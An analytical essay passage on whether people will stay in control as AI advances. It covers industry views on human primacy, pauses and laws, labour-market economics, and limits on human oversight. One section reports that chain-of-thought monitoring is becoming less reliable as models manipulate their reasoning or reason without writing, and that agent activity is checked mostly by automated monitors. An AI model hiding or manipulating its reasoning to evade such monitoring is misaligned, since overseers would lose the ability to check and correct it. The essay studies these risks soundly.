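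Ball doesn't claim to know what would follow. The machines might value people and share their wealth with them, a few people might hold enormous power, or everyone might lose power. He calls the expectation that human primacy will end in some such way the "silent consensus", and says that many people in the industry hold it but few say so aloud. According to The Harvard Crimson's account of the lecture, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he added that they hold it because they think the outcome is inevitable, though not necessarily good.

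People's beliefs are hard to check if they mostly keep quiet about them. Richard Sutton says it openly, but he is one man. *Suicidal Compassion* (Hendrycks, 2026) goes further than Ball and claims that utilitarians at AI companies dream of a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to get it. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, publicly took the other side in November, in a post quoted in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. He wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and that avoiding one would probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path". His post gives Ball some support, because Wang rejects the outcome but still seems to think the industry is heading for it.

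Ball gives several reasons for refusing. First, he thinks freedom matters more than anything people would get in exchange. He had already written in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) that no amount of discovery or growth would be worth losing individual autonomy in the long run. He also thinks people have a claim to direct civilisation because they built it. In his view, AI systems may join the conversation, but it remains a human one. He calls this attitude "human chauvinism". Finally, he thinks the believers have been wrong about how quickly AI's effects would arrive. If someone had described today's AI to them five or ten years ago, he says, they would have predicted far more unemployment than there is.

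The last of these is really a reason to think there is still time, and Narayanan and Kapoor would agree with it. The claim from history is weaker than it sounds. Building a family firm doesn't give parents a right to run it forever, particularly if their children would run it better. Ball's case is strongest on autonomy, for the reason Pettit gave with his example of the kind master.

### Incentives, secrecy and virtue

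In August, Ball listed principles that would guide his team's work at OpenAI. Human institutions should keep the leading role in world affairs, even if they change so much that they seem alien to us. People should keep their autonomy in using AI, even if this means somewhat less security and growth. When an AI system does something that could seriously harm bystanders or their property, investigators should be able to trace the action to a responsible person or to an organisation that people control. A small class of risks requires collective action, but that action should be as narrow as possible.

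Ball apparently went further in the lecture. The Harvard Salient, a conservative student magazine, reports that he wanted society to stop building the kinds of AI that could end human primacy. He proposed agreements between government and industry, with incentives for the companies, because he feared that an outright ban would drive development underground, as happened with drugs. He was willing to consider limiting knowledge about AI to a trusted few, and perhaps nationalising the industry.

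The magazine's reviewer agrees with Ball that people should stay in charge but thinks he defends this badly. The reviewer objects that his plan could give a few companies, presumably including OpenAI, a state-backed monopoly and have taxpayers pay them to behave, and that he values human activity only for being human and says nothing about virtue. Ball hopes that people who use AI to ask bolder questions will become "a man expanded". The reviewer wonders who these expanded men would be, and remarks that making Sam Altman infinitely knowledgeable would not make him care more about human autonomy. According to the reviewer, Ball can't admit any of this because a company that sells AI to everyone can't tell its customers that some ways of using it are bad for them.

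The worry about monopoly is serious, though the review overstates how firmly Ball is committed to one. His August post says that no company or oligopoly should control the economy. According to The Crimson, he said that many liberal principles might have to go if companies run by AI began to beat those run by people. His remark was conditional, but the condition is the case in which people would need his advice. A liberal state ordinarily lets anyone start a business and lets customers choose where to buy. To keep people in charge of Ball's imaginary company, the state would have to forbid an arrangement that its owners and customers both prefer. That would take strong powers, and Ball has not yet explained how to stop officials or favoured companies from abusing them.

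The objection about virtue is less damaging. A law can let people decide for themselves without dictating their choices, and citizens who disagree about the good life can still agree that they don't want machines to settle it for them. But the magazine is right that secure rights won't keep people in charge if most of them would rather not make the effort. As with the industry's other warnings, OpenAI's commercial interest doesn't show that Ball is wrong.

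### A rival who doesn't wait

Ball used to doubt that anyone could make such a choice. In a 2024 essay that the Alexander Hamilton Institute summarised with approval, he wrote that there is no "we" who decides where technology goes, and that "History does not unfold by show of hands." When Wiblin interviewed him in late 2025, Ball already thought superintelligence very likely within twenty years, but he still said that a democratic government was meant to react to events, not anticipate them. His older view is a good objection to his newer one. He can partly answer it, because even though nobody decides for humanity, a legislature can decide who may dismiss a worker in its own territory.

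Competition is the harder problem, because a company that pays people to check its AI can be undercut by a rival that doesn't. Suppose two delivery companies each take in 100 million a year and spend 98 million, including 4 million on people who check their AI's decisions. Each makes a profit of 2 million. One dismisses its checkers, cutting its costs to 94 million, and lowers its prices by 3 per cent. If it keeps the same amount of business, it takes in 97 million and makes 3 million. The other has to match those prices to keep its customers, and then loses 1 million a year while it keeps its checkers. If a law requires both companies to have checkers, both can go back to making 2 million, and customers pay slightly more. But the law fails if a third company can serve the same customers from a country without it.

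This example assumes that the checkers find no costly mistakes. If they prevent mistakes that cost more than 4 million a year, a company that dismisses them will lose money, and competition will keep people at work without any law requiring it. Narayanan and Kapoor think most high-stakes work is in this position today because AI is unreliable. Some customers may also pay extra to deal with a person. In the interview *Dean Ball (OpenAI): "We should not think about AI as a race"* (Berruezo, 2026), Ball suggests that human contact might become a luxury. But a company can have people serve customers and leave the decisions to AI, so that luxury would not give people much control.

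Ball argues that the race between countries is itself a mistake. In September he wrote that human experts can't, or soon won't be able to, guarantee that the most advanced systems won't do dangerous and unpredictable things. According to Exame's *'É hora de encerrar a corrida da IA', diz executivo da OpenAI* (2026), he asked whether he should be envious because another country will be quicker to build machines that it can't control either. If nobody can control these systems, a government that understands this has no reason to race to build them. This is a good argument about AI that escapes its owners, but it works less well for irrelevance, because the AI in Ball's imaginary company is perfectly obedient and makes its owners rich. A country full of such companies might gain an advantage over its neighbours while its own people lost their influence. In the same week, President Trump dismissed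 the danger to human survival and said his priority was staying ahead of China.

### Pauses, promises and one order

Companies slowed down in 2026, which many people had thought competition would never allow. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had stopped one kind of training for two weeks in August, after the break-in at Hugging Face, and had held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The Associated Press reported that in late September OpenAI again paused training of its latest models. OpenAI also withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra before release because of what Zvi, in *AI #188*, calls alignment failures.

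Each company decided for itself when to stop and restart, and the pauses covered only part of its work. OpenAI replaced the model it withdrew with a cheaper one, GPT-6.1 Sol. Zvi reports in *AI #195* that by 19 November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, while Anthropic had a new model of its own and was about to sell shares to the public. The companies paused because their systems were misbehaving. They were making AI safer to use, but none of them was asking whether people would still have decisions to make if AI were safe.

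Other efforts in 2026 sought collective restraint. An open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" and Amodei's September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* both asked for control over how fast the most capable systems advance. Amodei wanted outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination across the industry, and cooperation between countries. The news agency ANI reported that he committed Anthropic to the first step alone and that Altman promised to match him. Later that month, the heads of the leading companies signed a White House accord on AI safety. Its supporters call it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. It gave the companies permission to meet and agree on safety standards, which can otherwise be risky under competition law.

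The parties to any such agreement need a way to tell whether the others are keeping it. In October, a charitable fund offered between 5 and 20 million dollars for ways to help laboratories inspect one another. In November, Zvi's *AI #196* reported that OpenAI had published how the "perplexity" of its models had improved over time and proposed this as a measure of pace. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so a lower figure is better. The proposal is useful because people have to be able to see how fast progress is before they can limit it. But OpenAI supplies its own figures, and an agreement would still need rules for what happens to a company that goes too fast.

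Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* mentions a theory that AI companies are calling for a slower pace because they want to spend less on a race that nobody can win. Whether or not the theory is true, a pause that saves a company money is poor evidence that the company would pause when doing so was expensive.

Laws are better evidence, because companies can't drop them when they become inconvenient. In September 2026 California banned employers from firing people based solely on an AI system's decision. In May, Zvi's *AI #170* reported that Illinois had passed a bill requiring independent audits of developers, just after the White House had indefinitely postponed a federal order on AI. Contracts can also reserve decisions for people. Anthropic's 2024 agreement with the American defence department restricted the use of its AI in weapons that find, track and kill people with no human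 involved. Persuasion, in its interview with Ball, describes the later fight over that restriction and another on mass surveillance. The customer was a government, so it is doubtful that governments will always support leaving decisions to people.

The year's most forceful and least orderly intervention came in the summer, when American officials ordered Anthropic's model Fable offline with 90 minutes' notice. It stayed offline for a few weeks. Zvi says the order was based on a misunderstanding and complains that the system remains "fully ad hoc". The decision may have been bad, but it refutes the common argument that governments can't stop a leading developer. A government can do so in an afternoon, at least while the developer's offices and data centres are within its reach.

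### A rule that costs something

The order against Fable was binding and caused Anthropic some loss, but it applied to one model for a few weeks and didn't reserve any decision for people. California's law does reserve one, but an employer can easily comply by keeping a manager to approve what the software recommends. If she approves forty dismissals an hour without reading them, the law has protected her job, but very little human judgement goes into the decisions.

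Stronger evidence would be a rule that a legislature wrote in advance for every large developer, and that a leading developer obeyed even though it lost money or customers by doing so. The rule might require people to approve each major step in AI research, or keep a company's investment decisions with directors who can be sued. It would have to stay in force after the alarm that produced it had faded, and while firms abroad were moving faster. In November Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Obeying such a law would certainly lose developers enough money or customers to meet this standard, but her call is only a proposal.

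Officials could also learn a lot from rules they already have. California, for example, could ask employers how often managers rejected the software's advice to fire someone, how long the managers took to decide, and whether the employer held the delay against them.

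## Will human work still be needed?

People would depend less on laws that reserve decisions for them if employers still had good reasons to hire them. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), Noah Smith argued that employers might have such reasons even if AI became better than people at every job. His argument relied on comparative advantage, which depends on what each producer gives up to do a job. A venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary still pays the secretary to type, because he would otherwise spend that time typing instead of making deals. AI needs computing power, which is limited at any moment, so computing power used to diagnose patients can't also be used to design bridges.

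### Six minutes of machine time

Suppose that in an hour, an AI unit (a fixed amount of computing) can do either 100 analyses or 50 care tasks, while a person can do either one analysis or five care tasks.

| | Analyses per hour | Care tasks per hour | Analyses given up for each care task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unit | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Person | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

The person should do care work, even though the AI unit is ten times as good at it. The unit would need six minutes to do the five care tasks she completes in an hour, so each hour she spends on care frees enough machine time for ten more analyses. If she spent the hour on analyses instead, she would free only 36 seconds.

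Suppose an AI unit can do an hour of a care worker's job in six minutes. If the unit rents for $500 an hour, those six minutes cost $50, so an employer would pay her up to $50 an hour. If the rent falls to $20, the most she can earn is $2 an hour. She still has a comparative advantage in care, and somebody can still gain by hiring her, but the wage may be too low to live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI* compares such workers to horses, which people still keep for entertainment but in far smaller numbers than before the car.

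Her $2 an hour still buys ten analyses or five care tasks, exactly as $50 did before, because the AI unit, at $20 an hour, supplies analyses at 20 cents and care tasks at 40 cents. Whether she can live on $2 an hour depends on the prices of things that cheap AI doesn't make cheaper, most likely land and energy. Smith takes seriously the danger that she couldn't. He says horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things, but they needed city land for stables and people to look after them, and cars made better use of both. People and AI likewise both need energy. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he complained that readers had taken it as a promise of good jobs. He had said only that such jobs were possible if something limited the amount of AI without limiting people, and he now presents the essay as a case for laws that stop data centres from taking too much land and energy.

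Her maximum wage also falls if AI gets better at care. A unit that can do 100 care tasks an hour needs only three minutes to do her work, and three minutes costs $25 at the old rent of $500 an hour. Smith replies to readers who expect computing to become almost free that a richer world would keep finding more valuable uses for AI, so the rent would keep rising. In this example, the rent would have to double to $1,000 to keep her maximum wage the same. That could happen, but it doesn't follow from comparative advantage.

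The example leaves out the time the AI unit would spend giving her instructions and checking her work. If that takes six minutes of each hour, she saves the unit no time and isn't worth hiring at any wage. Duvenaud made the same point about hiring twelve-year-olds. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, objects more generally that the theory depends on simplifying assumptions that fail in a world very unlike the one it came from. The assumption that supervision takes no time looks like one of them.

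### Work that limits growth and work that doesn't

Comparative advantage alone isn't enough to predict what people will earn, because that also depends on what an hour of computing will cost. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo tries to work this out. He assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every kind of paid work if it has enough computing, and that the supply of computing will grow without limit.

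He calls work a *bottleneck* if, without more of it, the economy would eventually stop growing or the work's price would rise without limit. His examples include science, national defence, growing food and producing energy. Work is *supplementary* if the rest of the economy can grow without more of it and without its price rising very far. He suggests crafts, hospitality, the courts and perhaps academic economics.

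Smith's essay suggests that people might keep working as doctors indefinitely while AI does the engineering. Restrepo argues that this division can't last if medicine is a bottleneck. The number of human doctors is limited, so as engineering grew, a shortage of medicine would hold back everything else until it became worthwhile to have AI do medicine too. People could still work as doctors, but an hour of their work would then be worth only the computing it saved. People in supplementary work that hasn't been automated would earn less than the cost of the computing needed to replace them, because employers would otherwise automate the work.

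A worker's hourly wage is at most *A* × *α*, where *α* is the number of units of computing needed to do an hour of her work and *A* is the amount an extra unit of computing adds to the economy's output. For the care worker, *α* is a tenth of an AI hour and *A* is $500. Restrepo finds that *A* settles at a fixed level above zero once computing is abundant, so wages settle too, and the ever-rising rent that Smith expects doesn't appear. That rent can appear in a second version of the model, where AI also does scientific research. Better technology then makes each unit of computing and each hour of labour more productive, so wages can keep rising, though total output rises faster.

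Either way, the labour share of income falls towards zero. Suppose 1,000 people earn $50 an hour each and 100 AI units earn their owners $500 an hour each. Workers and owners each receive $50,000 an hour in total, so the labour share is half. If hourly earnings per person and per AI unit stay the same, the labour share falls to 10 per cent with 900 AI units and 1 per cent with 9,900.

Restrepo expects all human brains together to eventually provide only a tiny part of the world's computing power. He cites estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second and could eventually reach 10⁵⁴, while a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. On the same estimates, however, today's computers match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. If replacing a worker took as much computing as simulating her brain, the future he describes would be a long way off. But much work probably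 takes far less, as adding up a column of figures already does.

### Why pay might not fall

Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before computers could do any work. If a small but representative group of them moved to a zone without AI and worked as people used to, they would produce as much as such a group did in the past. But a competitive economy already uses workers where they add most to output, so moving them can't increase the total. They must therefore have been adding at least that much before they moved, and in such an economy people earn what they add.

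However, the zone also needs farmland and fuel, and the AI economy might outbid it for both. Restrepo replies that the combined income from wages and land would still rise, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". But a tenant who owns only her labour could still lose income.

*Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025), a comment on the chapter, calls the gains to workers "much less assured" for another reason. Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, but today's workers already live in a partly automated economy. By his own account of the transition, if computing is plentiful and AI improves in jumps, people whose skills AI can't yet match can earn unusually high wages, which drop suddenly once it can. Workers could then earn less than they do now, but more than they would have in a world without computers.

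Restrepo, who sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, doesn't think good wages would answer the fear of irrelevance. He writes that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped work today, but in the world he describes, "we would not be missed."

### One task that AI can't do

Many economists expect people to remain scarce and valuable for a long time because some tasks, which they call *weak links*, will be hard to automate and will limit the gains from automating the rest. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert.

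AI can raise wages if people are still needed for some tasks. Suppose an economy has only two tasks, with AI doing an amount *a* of one and people doing an amount *b* of the other, and that total output is 1 ÷ (1/*a* + 1/*b*). *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses this kind of formula, in a less simple form, for whole industries. If *a* and *b* are both 10, output is 5, and in a competitive market workers receive half of it. If AI then becomes a hundred times as productive, *a* rises to 1,000 but output rises only to 9.9, and it could never pass 10 however good AI became. Workers now receive 99 per cent of output, so their income rises from 2.5 to 9.8. They gain because only they can do a task that is still needed, and they lose this advantage if AI learns to do it as well.

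Jones and Tonetti think something like this has shaped American growth since the Second World War. They estimate that if firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, the private business sector would have lost 87 per cent of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023. Better machines for the tasks already automated would have achieved little, because people would still have done the rest slowly by hand. In their simulation, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, incomes explode around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links.

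These figures come from a preliminary draft, and the two economists asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated each year, a step they call "heroic". Their argument conflicts with Restrepo's less than it seems to. He assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every task, and they find that growth explodes only once it can. We may therefore be able to use weak links to estimate how long human work will stay valuable, but not to conclude that it always will. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between economists' modest growth forecasts and the dramatic ones common in the AI industry to disagreement over these bottlenecks.

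Cost could delay automation even where AI can do the work. Thompson and colleagues cite computer vision research estimating that people would remain cheaper than AI at many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automating them halved every year. But they also report that better algorithms alone improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training computation would have. That is roughly a threefold improvement every year, so a forecast that assumes costs only halve may underestimate how quickly some kinds of work will be automated.

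### Paying for a person

Some work might stay with people because customers want a person to do it. In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas, an economist in Chicago, calls this the relational sector and includes teachers, nurses, therapists, tailors and live performers. He begins with Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making and cut staff to save money, then decided this was a mistake and hired more baristas for each shop.

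Imas expects AI to move workers into services whose value depends on the person who provides them, much as machinery moved workers off the land. Around 40 per cent of American workers farmed in 1900, and less than 2 per cent do now. As food became cheap, people spent the money they saved on other things. Imas thinks that once AI makes most goods cheap, people will spend more on these services. Rich households already spend much more than poor ones on restaurant meals, education and entertainment. In an experiment he ran with Graelin Mandel, bidders valued a human-made art print 44 per cent more when it was the only copy than when it was one of many. For prints made with AI, the difference was 21 per cent.

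Restrepo doubts that such preferences would last if machines became much better. He imagines an AI therapist that is always available, never tires and has the combined skill of the best human therapists, and he asks whether any parent would deny a sick child superior treatment because it lacked a human touch. He is probably right about the sick child, but he is less convincing about sport. As Thompson and colleagues point out, people value the human struggle itself in sport, and it is hard to see how computing could replace that.

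People can also want a person without creating a paid job, as when a girl wants her father at the school play. Imas notes that relational industries employ nearly 50 million Americans, but many of those jobs exist because no machine can yet change a dressing or control a class of eight-year-olds. The figure doesn't show how many customers would still pay for a person if a machine could do the job equally well.

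The economist Philip Trammell raised a stronger objection in a comment under Imas's essay. Rich people have probably spent more than poor people on human performers since the Dark Ages. Societies have become hundreds of times richer since then, yet they still spend almost none of their income on performers, because inventors kept creating new things to buy. Trammell's comparison is the better guide to the distant future because it follows societies as they grow richer, whereas the spending of rich households today shows only what people buy from the goods and services available now. Imas accepts that the labour share may fall, though he doesn't expect it to reach zero.

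### What happened to young workers

The best-known evidence that AI is already reducing the demand for human work concerns people in their early twenties. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, to follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time staff. The study sorted occupations into fifths by how far language models could do their tasks.

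Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11 per cent, while the number in other occupations grew by about 10 per cent. This left 19 per cent fewer young people in the exposed jobs than if those jobs had kept pace with the others, up from 15 per cent fewer in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap, and total employment at the firms studied rose by about 6 per cent. Employers mostly hired fewer beginners rather than dismissing existing staff. The falls were mainly in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them, rather than as an aid.

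Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these facts early indicators and say they haven't measured what AI caused. Remote work is one rival explanation. Jobs that people can do from home are often screen-based jobs that a language model can also do, and a firm whose senior staff work from home may find it harder to train beginners. The gap remains when the researchers adjust for remote work or leave out technology firms. But it shrinks when they adjust for education, and it is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys.

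*You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper that uses government data, also finds that hiring of young workers fell in exposed industries soon after ChatGPT appeared. But it finds some signs of change as early as the start of the pandemic, and discusses remote work as a possible reason. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) quotes the European Central Bank as saying that the evidence doesn't yet show whether the pattern is due specifically to generative AI or remote work.

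The timing makes it hard to blame AI for the whole gap. Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment* notes that only 3.7 per cent of American firms reported using AI in September 2023, and that graduates had been losing ground to other workers for years before that. Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue that the diagnosis drawn from an earlier version of the payroll study is flawed. According to ABC News' *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?* (2026), the study's researchers accepted in February that AI's effects might have begun as late as 2024. But the gap was still growing in mid-2026, long after American interest rates had peaked, so higher borrowing costs are a poor explanation for its recent growth.

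The 19 per cent figure may also overstate the loss. If a graduate who would have become a programmer takes a hotel job instead, there is one fewer young worker in exposed jobs and one more in the comparison group. Both changes widen the gap, even though she still has a job.

Other figures for 2026 are mixed. *The Capability Transfer* puts unemployment among recent American graduates at 5.6 per cent in the second quarter and reports that 42 per cent were underemployed, which usually means working in a job that doesn't require a degree. But the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* finds that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are considerably less likely to work in exposed occupations, and takes this as a sign that AI is not the main cause. Employers surveyed in the autumn planned to hire 2.4 per cent fewer graduates from the class of 2026, but by the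 spring they planned to hire 5.6 per cent more.

NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes a study of more than 21,000 American firms. The firms that spent the most on AI increased their entry-level staff by 12 per cent in the two years after adopting it. This is evidence against the idea that firms buy AI mainly to avoid hiring beginners. But successful firms may buy more AI and also hire more people, and they may take customers from rivals, which then hire fewer. AI has probably reduced hiring in some of the most exposed jobs, but nobody has shown how much of the gap it explains.

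### A test for far more capable systems

Even if we could measure AI's effects so far perfectly, we would learn little about the effects of systems that could do nearly everything. In the two-task economy, workers prosper while AI improves at its own task, and they lose their advantage only when it can also do theirs. Smith describes a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh with a similar result: wages partly collapse when machines take over the last human task. Strong employment in 2026 therefore doesn't rule out very weak demand for human work later. Weak hiring in a few occupations doesn't prove the pessimists right either, since typists and travel agents lost most of their work to machines while total employment kept growing.

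Economists would learn more from the labour share if they tracked it alongside the cost of the computing that could replace a worker. If weak links still protect people, cheaper computing should make their remaining tasks more valuable, and the labour share should hold up or rise. If the future Restrepo describes is arriving, the share should fall steadily as computing becomes cheaper and more plentiful. The American share has been so steady that a long fall would stand out, though it could have other causes, such as companies with little competition keeping more of their income as profit.

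Wage data from particular jobs would help separate these causes. Suppose AI can do every task bookkeepers are known to do, and the price of AI bookkeeping halves. If bookkeepers' pay then falls by about half, the cost of computing is setting their wage, as in Restrepo's formula. If their pay hardly moves, customers may want a person, the law may require one, or bookkeepers may do something useful that nobody had identified. Researchers could test Imas's prediction by tracking spending on human teachers, carers and performers as incomes rise and the machine versions improve.

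A long fall in the labour share would be more informative than a steady or rising share, because workers in the two-task economy receive 99 per cent of all income just before AI learns to do their job.

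## Can people understand and direct systems that outpace them?

People who no longer earn much from their work could still decide what AI does, just as a retired owner can decide what happens to her factory. How well they could do this depends on what they need to understand. A person can set the aim, check that a result is right, or follow how it came about without being able to do the other two.

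A person can understand a system, direct it or check it for faults without being able to do the other two. An off-duty pilot flying to Lisbon as a passenger can follow much of what the crew is doing from the sound of the engines and the movement of the flaps, but she can't check the instruments from her seat. Her employer, who doesn't know how a wing works, chose the destination. If the plane runs off the runway, an accident inspector can prove in a laboratory that a bolt was too weak without following all the calculations behind the aircraft's design, but he has no say in where anyone flies.

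The employer can set the aim because he can tell whether he got what he asked for. He will hear if the plane lands in Madrid. If he had asked for the safest possible flight, he could learn very little from one safe landing and would need somebody like the inspector. So people can direct a system they can't follow as long as they, or someone they trust, can check what it does, and losing that ability would be much worse than being unable to follow the system.

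### Steps that nobody can survey

People lost the ability to follow many computations long before ChatGPT. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), the philosopher Paul Humphreys discussed "epistemic opacity", in which no person can survey all the steps of a computation. Someone who examined one step every second for seventy years, without sleeping, would get through about 2.2 billion steps, which an ordinary laptop can do in about a second. According to San Pedro, Humphreys thought such problems came largely from the "anthropocentric predicament" of people having to understand and evaluate methods that depend on computers.

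People can sometimes check a system's output even when they can't follow how it was produced. A meteorologist can't survey every step of a weather simulation, but she can compare its forecasts with the actual weather, and after thousands of forecasts she knows how far to trust it. Formal proofs are even easier to check, because a small program can verify each line. Machine-written policy is harder to check than machine-written mathematics. A government that asks AI how to raise the birth rate may wait twenty years to find out whether the advice was good, and it can't rerun those years without the advice to compare the results.

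Beisbart (2021) thinks Humphreys defined opacity too narrowly, and instead describes it as a method's resistance to being known and understood. AI shows why the difference matters. Each number in a weather simulation at least stands for something, such as the air pressure over Ireland, but a language model multiplies billions of numbers that nobody chose. A person who surveyed every multiplication might still have no idea why the model gave its answer.

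### Reading the machine's notes

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes that AI is "grown more than designed". Developers repeat a fairly simple optimisation step an enormous number of times, which produces a very complicated system. They can find small mechanisms inside it, much as neuroscientists do in a brain, but they can't fully describe how the whole system works. Pachocki says the largest training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them and get harder to interpret as the systems improve. He also says that current methods improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to measure. AI's progress is therefore clearest in the areas where people least need to rely on their own judgement.

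One way to follow a system that outpaces people is to read what it writes while it works. Reasoning models produce intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI rewards a model for its results but tries not to reward or punish what it writes in its chain of thought, so that training gives it no direct incentive to hide a bad intention there. If this works, people can follow a system that is better at the task than they are.

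Pachocki calls this monitoring critical, but says OpenAI's ability to rely on it is "progressively diminishing". He gives three reasons:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, so it can't keep the reasoning entirely free from supervision.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
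- They can also do more without writing anything down.

He hopes researchers can improve matters, perhaps by training monitors that also look directly at activity inside the network. His essay gives no figures for how fast the notes are becoming less reliable, so outsiders can't judge how much time is left. But he calls this kind of monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" for testing whether its alignment methods work, and a company has little to gain from exaggerating the weaknesses of a method it depends on.

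He concludes that people must remain part of the process by which AI improves, and that the future must stay in human hands. He acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to achieve this aim. He wants developers to improve alignment and monitoring as AI advances, and to slow down together when they aren't confident in either. However, people could be "part of the process" in name only, like a manager who approves forty dismissals an hour without reading them.

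### What the companies measured

*Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's account of how it uses AI in its own work, appeared on the same day as Pachocki's essay. It says that people still set the company's research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. OpenAI doesn't measure any of this directly. The closest measurement it reports is the share of its coding agents' text that is high-level planning, which is minimal. That is weak evidence that people still set the direction, because a goal can be stated in a few words even when it determines a large amount of work.

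In OpenAI's measurements, people intervened at least once in over half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would have taken a person an estimated four to eight hours. The figure covers 2026 up to July. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. The company calls these measurements preliminary.

So people still contributed to most successes of that length, although agents achieved many without help. The figure doesn't show what people contributed. One researcher may have stopped an agent because she saw a flaw in its statistics, and another may have typed "try again" because the program crashed. A fall in the intervention rate would also be hard to interpret. Agents might need less help, or people might have stopped looking closely enough to notice when they did.

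Anthropic's best-known figure is that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic examined internal work records, including Slack messages, and rated the work on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the "leads" level, AI completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. Over 90 per cent of the work was at that level or the one below, where AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. None of the measured work was fully autonomous.

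Both companies measured themselves, using records that the public can't see, and their figures aren't comparable. A task that Claude "leads" might need five human interventions or none. Amodei has promised to let outside evaluators into Anthropic, and they are to have access comparable to its employees', Ghaffary reported for Bloomberg in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. These evaluators could at least check how the company sorted its work.

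But even if these figures were accurate, they wouldn't show whether the supervisors understood the work. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) make this criticism of both companies in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They consider OpenAI's intervention rate the closest to a measure of understanding, though still a poor one, and point out that a person can supervise and approve work at Anthropic's "leads" level without understanding it.

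Some people at AI labs say their understanding is already slipping. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who says he barely looks at raw code anymore and that colleagues increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world". An Anthropic employee describes days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." These are remarks by a few people, and programmers had bad days before AI. But they suggest that there can be too much work for people to follow well before any single piece becomes too difficult. Bodkin and colleagues expect volume to be a more urgent problem than difficulty.

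In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Software checked all their actions, usually within seconds. A separate system flagged about 100,000 records of agent activity a week for more automated review and passed about 50 of the most important, or one in 2,000, to people. Software alone handled the rest. People therefore check the records that software selects. This may be a sensible use of their time, since nobody could read 100,000 records a week with much care.

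### Three times the code

The best evidence of what happens when AI produces work faster than people can check it comes from a company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at the company and draws on records of 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which another developer normally reviews before it is added to the product. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

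Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company also had more developers, so its total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing code grew only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many changes to review, and the typical change had grown from 35 lines to 61.

The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. Many of these reviews were silent approvals, in which the reviewer accepts a change without writing anything. The share that received a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Meanwhile, the share that received an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. If a company with 1,000 changes a month followed the same path, the numbers would look roughly like this:

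| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 1,000 | 3,100 |
| Changes a person reviewed | 890 | 2,110 |
| Changes a person commented on | 390 | 650 |
| Changes no person reviewed | 110 | 990 |

About nine times as many changes would go through without any human review, even though people would review and comment on more code than before.

The researchers looked for signs that the product had got worse and found none. Developers sometimes undo a faulty change after accepting it, and the share of changes undone this way fell slightly. In the two weeks after a developer's AI-written change went in, she was no more likely to start fixing a bug in the same part of the code than to start a new feature there. The clearest drawback was that AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer than others to get from the first human review to acceptance, even when the researchers compared changes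 of the same size by the same person in the same month.

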